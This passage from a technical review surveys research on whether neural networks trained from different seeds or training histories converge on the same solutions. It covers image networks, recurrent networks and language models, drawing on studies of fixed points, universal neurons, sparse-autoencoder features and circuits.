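Sensitivity also depended on the training setup. Networks were more stable when they were wider and shallower, or when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start, but even both changes together did not remove the early sensitivity. Networks already trained on another task withstood much larger disturbances, but more of this earlier training did not always help. Kwok and colleagues trained the language model BERT further on specific tasks, starting from versions saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the tasks, the version with the most previous training had the highest barriers.

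### Different histories, same final training

A disturbance changes the weights once, whereas a training history can push them in a particular direction for a long time. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether later training erases the effects of such a history, using pairs of small image networks trained on handwritten digits. Each pair started from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes through the data and then 5 to 9 for another ten, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.

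Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks reached 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps of the shared training. Mutlu then compared their internal activity using a history score, which is 1 minus the average CKA similarity at two layers, so 0 means perfect similarity.

| Comparison | Pairs | Average history score |
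|---|---|---|
| When accuracy first matched | 16 | 0.139 |
| After 10,000 shared steps | 20 | 0.153 |
| After 50,000 shared steps | 5 | 0.190 |
| When accuracy first matched, upright and rotated digits | 5 | 0.162 |

In the last row, both stages of the training history used the same ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other, so the effect does not depend on learning separate sets of digits. The five pairs that trained for longest showed no sign of converging. Their average score rose from 0.153 to 0.190 between 10,000 and 50,000 steps, but with so few pairs the rise could be due to chance.

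The study needs a baseline, but it reports no history scores for pairs that learned the digits in the same order or for pairs with unrelated seeds. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that a change to one early weight could make two networks diverge, even if they had learned the same thing first. If such pairs also scored about 0.15, Mutlu's result would show that early differences of any kind persist, rather than that task order has a special effect.

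Persistence may also mean only that training had stalled, which is more likely here because Mutlu used no weight decay. An ordinary ReLU unit passes back no gradient when its input is negative, so it cannot adjust. Replacing these units with a version that passes back a small gradient lowered the score after 50,000 steps from 0.155 to 0.115. The score fell in all five pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

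The two training histories left the networks with much the same information about the digits. Mutlu froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its internal activity. With 500 labelled examples per digit, average accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points between the two histories.

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily, with training and test performance improving together. Both routes led to the same features, but in one regime of steady training the researchers could compress a network by a factor of 25, five times as much as they could after grokking. One task in the related conference abstract, *Same features, different encodings* by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, was to classify the phases of a simple model of a magnet. The networks learned to calculate the magnet's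 energy whichever route they took. On these tasks, the training route affected how compactly a network stored its solution more than which features the solution used.

### Seeds that split between algorithms

Language models provide clearer cases in which the seed determines which algorithm is learned. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to read sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and predict the order of the objects after each one. Each model learned one of two methods.

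The associative method combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rearrangements it can cover doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100, because $2^7 = 128$. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and the parity method first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. This rules out half of the possible final orders, which leaves three out of six when there are three objects. The model then uses a pairwise procedure to find which of the three is right.

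Some models learned the parity method and others the associative method, even when runs differed only in the order of the training data. Several measurements gave consistent results about which method each model used. In the parity models, a linear readout could recover the parity from early layers, and certain attention heads focused on the odd rearrangements. The strongest of these heads did so at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 6% for any head in the associative models. Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but do not prove that a model runs it exactly as described.

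The methods have different intermediate steps, so the models learned different algorithms and not just different circuits. The difference also has practical consequences, because the associative models generally remained accurate on longer sequences. With three objects, the models with the parity method grouped the six possible orders into three pairs, but the pairs differed between runs.

The split appeared early in training. Models that ended with the parity method first learned parity across the full length of the sequences and then learned the exact order, while the associative models learned both together. Li and colleagues could usually tell the methods apart after 10,000 training steps, so they classified models at that point in their experiments on what causes the split. They did not test whether much longer training would make one method replace the other.

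### Seeds that split between rules of grammar

Two runs can also agree on all the training data but follow different rules on other inputs. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions. A model can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which English follows). Every training question was compatible with both rules. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule moves "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical question.

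Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures. All the models were perfect on new sentences of the ambiguous kind. On sentences that separate the rules, every run whose accuracy had stabilised scored either 100% or 0%. In the other runs, accuracy on these sentences went up and down throughout training. These runs do not fit the account in which the first adequate circuit stays fixed, because they kept changing after they had mastered the training task.

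Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had earlier linked such splits to the loss landscape in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They fine-tuned many copies of the same BERT model, varying only the initial weights of a new output layer and the order of the data. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some copies relied on shared words, a strategy that would wrongly accept "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat." Others relied more on sentence structure.

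Copies with similar strategies tended to have low-loss straight paths between them, while copies with different strategies had barriers between them. Juneja and colleagues then followed copies fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. Those near the edge of the word-matching cluster sometimes drifted towards the other cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly into it. We would expect this pattern from a task with two attractors. But the clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary test data, so they may partly reflect how well each copy had learned the task.

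In these models, unlike in grokking, the basin did indicate which strategy a network would use. The two findings are compatible because Juneja and colleagues compared separate fine-tuned models by the straight lines between their weights, while the post on grokking was about what a single network builds before its outputs change.

### What changes the odds

The seed has most influence when the rest of the training setup does not strongly favour one solution. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the result depended on how often the data contained a clause in the middle of another clause, like "who doesn't sing" in the unicorn sentence. Such sentences would have revealed the rule in the question task, so the models saw them in a separate task of copying statements. Without any such sentences, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were of this kind,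 the models tended strongly towards it. The seeds split clearly only when the copying task mixed statements with and without such clauses.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, which method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and earlier training. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the associative and parity methods, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had been pretrained and the parity method if they had not. Model size made little difference.

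Li and colleagues could also use earlier training to control which method a model learned, which otherwise depended on the seed. Pythia models that would have learned the associative method learned the parity method instead if they were first trained to predict parity. Untrained models always learned the associative method if they were first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents in which some symbols tended to occur together. Training first on random documents had no such effect, and neither did starting with short sequences, after which two of five models learned the associative method and three the parity method. The final task was the same in every case, so neither method is the only attractor for it.

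Outcomes can become more consistent as models get larger. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did not. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model at each size could mistake this gradual rise for a sudden new ability.

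Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, then continued training each version on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions.

| Share of multiple-choice questions in training | Result across 80 versions |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near 0% |
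| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All scored around 25% or more |

Random guessing gives 25%, so the versions near zero had not even learned to answer in the right format. All 80 versions of a model three times as large scored roughly at or above the level of guessing with only 10% of such questions. The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss instead of counting right answers, so the split was not an artefact of strict scoring. These experiments show that the seed can decide whether a model learns a skill, but they measured only performance, so they don't show whether all the successful models learned it in the same way.

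Design choices that make training smoother can also reduce the influence of the seed. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks from 40 seeds on each of several tasks and divided each run into stages using 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. The runs on modular addition went through different sequences of stages, and some generalised thousands of passes through the data earlier than others, but all 40 runs on a standard set of photographs went through the same sequence.

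The networks and training procedures caused this contrast, rather than the tasks. When Hu and colleagues removed two standard stabilising features from the image network, its runs began to differ. When they added stabilising features to the networks that grok, this removed most of the delay before generalising and much of the variation between seeds. The modular-addition runs that took different routes all reached low loss in the same final stage, so different routes do not by themselves show that the runs learned different solutions.

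## What do large samples of recurrent networks show?

Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on simplified laboratory tasks, such as remembering a signal or comparing two pulses, and treat the trained networks as hypotheses about how the brain might do the same. These networks often have only about 100 neurons, so researchers can train thousands of them. Because a recurrent network applies the same rule at every time step, researchers can also compare the rules of two networks directly.

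### Fixed points and line attractors

At each step, a recurrent network combines its previous activity $h_{t-1}$ with a new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A fixed point of a recurrent network is a pattern of activity that the network's update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. For example, a single neuron with no input that follows the rule $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has fixed points at 0, 0.957 and −0.957. If its activity starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64, and eventually settles at 0.957. If it starts at −0.1, it settles at −0.957. The two outer points are stable and the middle one is unstable, so the neuron's activity can store whether its last strong input was positive or negative.

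Suppose a neuron adds each input to its previous activity, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$. When the input stops, the neuron stays at the total it has reached, so every value is a fixed point. In a larger network, such fixed points can form a line attractor, which is a line to which nearby activity returns. Trained networks only approximate a line attractor. A network that kept 99% of its total at each step would lose 63% of it over 100 steps without input.

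These attractors belong to the activity of a single network whose weights no longer change, whereas an attractor of training is a set of weight settings. If every training run produced a network with the same eight stable fixed points, each network's activity would have eight attractors, but training might have only one.

### The same fixed points in different designs

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's total input into its activity), three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 seeds. In the flip-flop task, the network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three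 channels and must report the last pulse on each. In the second task, it must produce a sine wave at a requested frequency. In the third, context-dependent integration, it must keep a running total of one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other.

The first comparison of the networks used a version of canonical correlation analysis to measure how similar the geometry of their activity was. On all three tasks, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. This measure partly reflects a network's design rather than what it has learned. In one case, a trained network correlated more closely with untrained networks than with a trained network that used the other activation function.

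The fixed points varied much less. A typical flip-flop network had eight stable points, one for each combination of remembered pulses, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable points between them directed activity from one corner to another. Three copies of the tanh neuron above, side by side, would produce roughly the same arrangement. They would have 27 fixed points, with the 8 stable ones at the corners and the unstable ones at the middle of the 12 edges, the middle of the 6 faces and the centre of the cube.

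Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared these layouts by starting each network slightly away from each of its fixed points 100 times and recording where its activity went. The maps were very similar across architectures. On the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each requested frequency, with activity circling it. On the integration task, all the architectures used approximate line attractors. The simplest architecture stored the total along one direction of activity, while the more complex ones spread it over many. The networks therefore shared a strategy but carried it out with different circuits, which fits weak universality.

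The comparison of flip-flop maps required networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those with an unusual number, less than 10% of the total. This was the comparison's one weakness, because the discarded networks are the most likely to have used another mechanism, although some may simply reflect a failed search for fixed points. The result is still good evidence about most networks, but it is weak evidence about these exceptions.

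### Tasks that divide networks into a few types

In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak report a result they describe as superficially opposite. Part of the reason is that a recurrent network uses the same weights repeatedly. Suppose a network has one weight $w$, multiplies its activity by $w$ at each step, and has to quadruple a number in two steps. Both $w = 2$ and $w = -2$ work. The loss has a local maximum at $w = 0$, so gradient descent reaches $2$ from any small positive start and $-2$ from any small negative one. The two networks give the same answer after two steps, but after three their answers have opposite signs.

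Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 networks with two neurons each to move from one state of activity to another in a fixed time. Some came to rest near the target, some kept circling past it, and some passed through it and then faded to zero. Some solutions formed a connected valley in weight space, and the kind of motion changed at a point along it. Other solutions lay on separate islands. This simple task therefore fits two of the rival accounts, the one with several basins and the one with a valley along which the mechanism changes.

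They then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of three tasks. In one task, interval reproduction, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and later a "Set" pulse, and has to respond after the same interval has passed again. Some networks followed one path of activity for the intervals before and after "Set". They counted down from 50 steps, the longest interval in training, and "Set" moved them to another point in the countdown. For a 30-step interval, the countdown has reached 20 when "Set" arrives, and the pulse has to move it to 30. Other networks used separate regions of activity for the two intervals.

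The difference showed in behaviour when the "Set" pulse arrived much later than it ever had in training. A network with a single countdown responded before the pulse because its countdown had run out. One of the networks with separate regions went round in a loop and kept waiting.

Turner and colleagues summarised each network as a graph of its possible states and the inputs that move it between them. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the networks on this task. Two of the four behaved alike during the intervals used in training and differed only after the response, so they could be counted as one type if only performance on the trained task matters. How common a type was also depended on the architecture. Some types appeared in every architecture tested, but the most common type in one gated architecture appeared in none of the 400 simple networks.

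When the same researchers tested networks on context-dependent integration, they found differences of degree rather than of kind, which agrees with the 2019 study.

### How task difficulty, size and regularisation change the spread

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much networks' solutions varied while changing one factor at a time. They trained 3,400 networks on flip-flop, sine-wave, delayed-discrimination and path-integration tasks, with 50 seeds for each condition. Delayed discrimination requires a network to compare two pulses separated by a delay, and path integration requires it to track its position from speed and direction.

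The researchers measured how much the networks differed in dynamics, weights and behaviour. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity from one step to the next, then calculated the distance between two networks' rules after rotating one to give the closest match. For weights, they calculated the distance between two networks' weights after reordering the neurons of one to give the closest match. For behaviour, they measured how much errors varied from network to network when trials or delays lasted twice as long as in training.

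| Change | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Stronger sparsity or low-rank penalty | Falls | Falls | Falls |

They made tasks harder mainly by adding channels, so a network had to perform several copies of the task at once. On delayed discrimination, they also tried a longer delay and a second output that gave the size of the difference. All three changes made the networks' dynamics more alike, as the contravariance principle predicts.

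At the same time, the networks' weights became less alike. Huang and colleagues attribute this to feature learning, the degree to which a network changes its random initial features instead of just learning to combine them. Harder tasks pushed the weights further from their random starting values. When the researchers strengthened feature learning without changing the task, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike. Behaviour on longer trials became more varied, possibly because the networks had overfitted the training conditions.

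Larger networks had more consistent dynamics when Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning roughly constant. Without this scaling, widening a network tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied.

The networks could still differ from one another even when their spread was smaller. On average, the dynamics of two different networks were about ten times as far apart as two samples of activity from a single network. An average distance doesn't show whether networks fall into separate types. If 50 networks were divided equally between two mechanisms, with a distance of 1 between networks that use different mechanisms and 0 between networks that use the same one, the average over all pairs would be 0.51. Networks that vary gradually, with no separate types, could have the same average. If the division were 45 to 5, the average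 would fall to 0.18, although both mechanisms would still exist. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct solutions for future work.

### Steering training away from the usual solution

Training more seeds reveals only the solutions that training tends to reach. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), Qian and Pehlevan deliberately looked for others. They first trained a reference network in the ordinary way. They then trained a second network on the same task with an additional penalty for resembling the first:

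$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,S(R_2, R_1)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ is 0.05. $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the activity of the reference and the new network on the same inputs, and $S$ is the share of $R_1$ that a linear map can predict from $R_2$. The method calculates $S$ after removing the part of each network's activity that drives the output. Two networks that solve the task must agree in that part, so penalizing that agreement would work against learning the task.

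The penalty depends on how well the new network's activity predicts the reference's, so the new network cannot escape it by adding noise. Suppose the reference stores one number, $s$, and the new network stores the same $s$ in one neuron and fills a second neuron with noise ten times as strong. Predicting the new network's activity from the reference would explain only 1/101 of its variance, or about 1%, which might suggest that the networks were different. Predicting the reference from the new network recovers $s$ perfectly, so the new network still receives the full penalty. Qian and Pehlevan show that added noise can also make networks that share a variable look different under centered kernel alignment.

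They produced a first alternative in this way, then a second with a penalty for resembling either earlier network. For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, using ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. The third task was to remember an angle during a variable delay and then report it.

| Task | Ordinary networks | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
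| Context-dependent integration | Two lines of nearly fixed points, one for each context | Oscillations, with the context visible in the shape of the path | Faster oscillations |
| Flip-flop | Eight stable points at the corners of a cube | Oscillations, with no stable point for any output | Points at the corners, but unstable ones |
| Remembering an angle | A ring of nearly fixed points | Rotating activity | Rotating activity, with poor performance |

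In the first alternative for the angle task, the direction of activity that encoded the angle rotated during the delay, whereas in ordinary networks it stayed still. Activity can keep changing and still preserve a memory. If two wheels turn at the same speed with one 40 degrees ahead of the other, both positions change constantly but the 40-degree lead remains. Qian and Pehlevan compare their networks to a theory in which the brain stores memories in the relative timing of two oscillations.

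The low similarity scores alone would be weak evidence that these solutions differ, because the method trained the networks to lower them. But the fixed points also differed, as did a separate measure of dynamics that the penalty had not targeted. The alternatives also performed differently in conditions that were rare or absent in training. When the input was very noisy, the second alternative for integration did moderately better than the ordinary networks, and the one for the flip-flop task also did better. On the angle task, the first alternative did better when both the noise and the memory load were high, but considerably worse when the load was low.

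The alternative solutions show that this architecture can work without storing information at stable fixed points. But all 40 networks trained in the ordinary way learned the familiar kind of solution on each task, which puts the rate of exceptions below about 7% for this mixture of starting scales.

However, ordinary networks typically performed better than the alternatives in the training conditions, and the flip-flop alternatives made small but noticeable errors. Some of the preference for the usual solution may therefore come from its lower loss rather than from a bias between equally good solutions. The similarity penalty may also have caused some of the errors, because training had to balance it against the task loss. With only one network of each kind for each task, it is hard to tell how well the alternatives could perform.

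Qian and Pehlevan did not test whether an alternative network would return to fixed points if training continued without the penalty, so it remains open whether the usual solution is an attractor in the strict sense.

### Why ordinary training favours persistent memory

In a later paper, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) explain part of the preference. They studied linear networks that receive a number and have to report it after a delay. Activity in these networks fades unless their internal connections sustain it.

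A neuron with no connection to itself keeps only $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of its activity after a delay of 5 time units, so its input weight has to be about 148 to compensate. With a self-connection of 1, the activity doesn't fade and an input weight of 1 is enough. The squared weights add up to about 22,000 in the first case and 2 in the second, so keeping the weights small favours memories that persist.

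Qian and Pehlevan show that, in networks of any size, the solution with the smallest weights keeps the number in a single persistent direction of activity. Under some simplifying assumptions, gradient descent from small initial weights finds a similar solution. But when they minimised activity instead, the best solutions they found passed the signal through many directions in turn and amplified it just before the answer was due. These networks stayed nearly silent for most of the delay, but they had much larger weights and were more sensitive to noise inside the network.

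So ordinary networks reach similar solutions partly because training favours small weights in all of them. Training that also rewarded low activity could favour a different solution to the same task.

### Which tasks go with convergence?

Turner and colleagues suggest that how much networks trained on the same task differ depends on when the task requires an informative output. The flip-flop, sine-wave and integration tasks require one at every moment, and networks trained on them had similar fixed points. Interval reproduction and delayed discrimination require only one response at the end of a trial, and the mechanisms varied among networks trained on them.

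Two later results don't fit this pattern. In 2025, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks on the angle task, which requires the remembered angle only after the delay, yet all 40 used a ring of fixed points. Network size may explain some of the difference, because their networks had 128 neurons and Turner and colleagues' had at most 50.

The other exception is Yamaguti and Nakamura's rhythm-switching task. The networks had to produce a rhythm continuously, but they switched between rhythms in different ways. The networks combined three mechanisms. One changed which neurons were most active, another changed the neurons' average activity and so the speed of oscillation, and the third changed the neurons' relative timing. Changing the timing can remove a rhythm from the network's average output without silencing any neuron, because two neurons that oscillate in exact opposition cancel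 out.

The rhythm task constrained the output much less than the sine-wave task did. The sine-wave networks had to match a particular value at every step. The rhythm networks only had to concentrate the power of their output in the right band, such as 8 to 13 cycles per second, and any amplitude, timing or frequency within that band was acceptable. How precisely a task specifies the output may therefore matter as much as how often it requires one.

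*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) shows that the size of a network's output weights affects how tightly a precise output constrains its internal activity. With an output weight of 10, activity of 0.1 in the right direction is enough to produce an output of 1, and the rest of the activity can do something else. Networks with large output weights could develop qualitatively different dynamics from different random starts, while the task constrained those with small output weights much more tightly. The amount of variation again depended on the task.

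Convergence is therefore most likely when a task specifies its output precisely, requires that output throughout and makes several demands at once. The third condition has the best support because Huang and colleagues varied the demands within each task. The evidence for the other two comes from comparing different tasks, usually in networks of different sizes. A more direct test would be to train Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks to produce exact waves instead of frequency bands and see whether they still switched rhythms in different ways.

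## Do large language models converge on the same mechanisms?

Researchers have found little agreement between the individual neurons of different language models, but much more between the steps that the models carry out on narrow tasks. A language model has to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, at every position in a text, and doing this well requires keeping track of grammar, names, topics and much else at the same time. Recurrent networks tended to converge on the same mechanisms when their tasks also required output throughout and made several demands at once, which is a reason to expect language models to converge too. However, language models are much larger than those networks, so they have more room to solve the same problem in different ways.

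### Few individual neurons match

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different random seeds, a setup that should favour agreement. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activity correlated best with that neuron's over 100 million tokens of text.

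With so many candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which preserves the layer's information but removes any special role for single neurons. They then calculated each neuron's excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

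Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is its correlation with one of the mixtures. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no principled threshold exists.

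In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or just over 1%. The figure was 4.16% for the small GPT-2 and 1.26% for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. A neuron with a close counterpart in one model usually had one in all the others.

Universal neurons usually had clear functions. Some were active on words that begin with a particular letter, one was active after a comma, and another in medical texts. One lowered the probability that the next token would be a number between 1700 and 2050, the range of most years. Universal neurons also tended to have larger weights than other neurons and to activate rarely but strongly.

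Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through to 5.71% at three quarters. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) were still universal at the next. These percentages can't be compared directly with those from the 2024 test, because Nandan and colleagues counted matches separately for each pair of models. For example, a neuron with an excess correlation of 0.7 in one model and 0.3 in each of the other three would count in one of their four comparisons, but its average of 0.4 would fail the 2024 test.

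They also found that silencing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while silencing all the others had little effect. If "all the others" means about 95% of the neurons, this is hard to believe, and the experiment needs replication. If the result holds up, the models' predictions depend heavily on the small fraction of neurons that recur across training runs.

The low rate of matching is weak evidence that the models learned different features. A feature is usually a direction that combines many neurons, so two models can share it without sharing any single neuron.

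### Features that match after a rotation

Researchers often look for features that are spread over many neurons by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Its encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activity. Explained variance measures the accuracy of the reconstruction, and is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average activity.

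*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, compares nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters, trained from different seeds. An autoencoder trained on one model failed on the others, with an explained variance below zero at every site from the third layer on. McCann then gave two models the same text, recorded their activity in tables $A_1$ and $A_2$, and found the rotation $R$ that minimises

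$$\|A_2R - A_1\|$$

After this rotation, the first model's autoencoder could rebuild the second model's activity with an explained variance between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations looked random. The distance between $R$ and the identity matrix averaged 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should give about $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$. This is unsurprising if the starting weights favour no direction. The seed would then determine the orientation of the features, just as it determines the order of the neurons.

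Good reconstruction after a rotation is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In a smaller model that McCann trained to match brackets, the autoencoder rebuilt random noise that contained none of the model's features. Its explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same average and the same correlations between dimensions as real activity. A high score therefore shows mainly that the rotated activity varies by the right amounts in the right directions.

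A more informative test is whether the same feature becomes active on the same words in both models. Before the rotation, the average correlation was below 0.08 at every site in the Pythia models. Afterward, it was 0.25 to 0.44, and 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. So the rotation revealed a real resemblance, but many features still had no close match.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When he trained a separate autoencoder on each model and compared their decoders without rotating anything, the best match for a feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at the intermediate layers. Each autoencoder had 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, so the best match for a randomly rotated feature would be only about 0.16. The autoencoders may all have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them, in which case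 their decoders would match each other regardless of what the language models had learned.

In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026) asks other researchers to examine the claim about random rotations most closely. He says a pair of models with at least ten billion parameters would refute his account if the rotation did not improve reconstruction. Noise scored so well that passing this test would be only weak evidence for his account. Comparing when individual features are active would be a harder test.

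*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) reports a coarser kind of agreement among the keys of nine GPT-2 and Pythia models. Keys are the vectors that attention compares with the current position to determine which positions to draw information from. Eight dimensions accounted for 57% to 89% of the variation in the distances between keys, far more than for random vectors. Balasubramanian reports that this collapse into a few dimensions recurs, but that the particular dimensions vary across architectures and seeds.

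The changing dimensions fit McCann's picture of models that differ in orientation. But a recurring shape is only weak evidence of a shared algorithm. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, most of the collapse remained after the tokens were shuffled, so it had little to do with the text's meaning. Similar signs of collapse appeared in models without standard attention.

Differences between the features found in separate models are also hard to interpret, because the extraction method can be unstable. A comparison of autoencoders across seeds therefore needs a baseline from several autoencoders trained on a single model.

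### Heads change while the steps stay the same

Induction heads were an early candidate for a circuit that every language model learns. Researchers found that these heads form after roughly two to five billion tokens of training in models of all sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports similar timing in most of the Pythia models studied, and examines what happened to circuits during the rest of the 300 billion tokens of training.

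Their main example was indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The Pythia models did this in three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in most of the models duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Another group of heads uses this to signal which name to avoid and where it is.
3. Name-mover heads use the signal to find the other name and copy it. Copy-suppression heads help by lowering the score of the repeated name.

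The heads that carried out these steps changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over.

To see whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect on the answer passed through the expected heads at each step. Suppose disabling every head that feeds the name movers lowers the right answer's lead by 10, and disabling only those that signal which name to avoid lowers it by 6. The expected heads then account for 60% of the effect. In all four models tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares stayed fairly stable even when heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

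Of these language model studies, this one comes closest to showing that training returns to an algorithm. A circuit lost one of its parts, and the model kept using the same steps with other parts. But nobody disturbed the model on purpose, so it is unclear whether training rebuilt the lost part or whether backup heads like those described earlier could already do its job.

Comparing Pythia models of different sizes gives only partly independent evidence of convergence. All the models learned from the same dataset, which could explain why they acquired skills after similar amounts of text. They also share a design and a training procedure, and checkpoints from the same run share a training history. Tigges and colleagues did not compare runs with different random seeds.

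Their test also started from an algorithm they already expected, and a share of just over 50% does not rule out a second method. They found that the smallest of the four models did not use duplicate-token heads, and that copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models but lowered the correct name's score in the GPT-2 circuit that earlier researchers had described.

Tigges and colleagues think models may be less likely to learn the same algorithm for harder tasks, which more algorithms can solve. Li, Guo and Andreas's results support this, since some of their models learned one method of tracking rearrangements and others learned another.

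### One direction for singular and plural

Schiffman compared models from four families: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters and differed in design, training text and the way they split text into tokens. For each model, Schiffman extracted an algorithmic core for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, using the preference score

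$$f = (\ell_{\text{are}} + \ell_{\text{were}}) - (\ell_{\text{is}} + \ell_{\text{was}})$$

where each $\ell$ is the model's score for that word. A positive value means that the model prefers a plural verb.

In all six models, the core was a single direction in the later layers. Reversing the activity along this direction made the models swap singular and plural verb forms. After "The key next to the cabinets", for example, the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. This also worked for verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the direction. With the direction continually reversed, GPT-2 Medium continued a sentence from the Declaration of Independence with "that all men is created equal".

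Schiffman then compared where the same prompts lay along each model's direction. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Any direction that separates singular from plural will give similar values to the same prompts, so some correlation is inevitable. But the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of the subject's number and of the distracting noun's number ("cabinets" in the example). The models were therefore also similar, to some extent, in which prompts they represented as more strongly singular or plural.

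This is good evidence that the models represent grammatical number in a similar way and use it to choose verbs. It is much weaker evidence that they find the subject in the same way, which is the harder part of the task. Number has only two values here, so there are few different ways to represent it once a model has computed it. The four-symbol Markov chain was an easy case for much the same reason.

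### A map that works in other models

Schiffman's second task, the indirect-object task that Tigges and colleagues studied, gives the models more freedom. A core at the last token was sufficient on its own, but removing it left the models' answers largely intact. Schiffman therefore looked for a pair of cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last token. The smallest pairs that were both necessary and sufficient had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, less than 5% of those available in each model.

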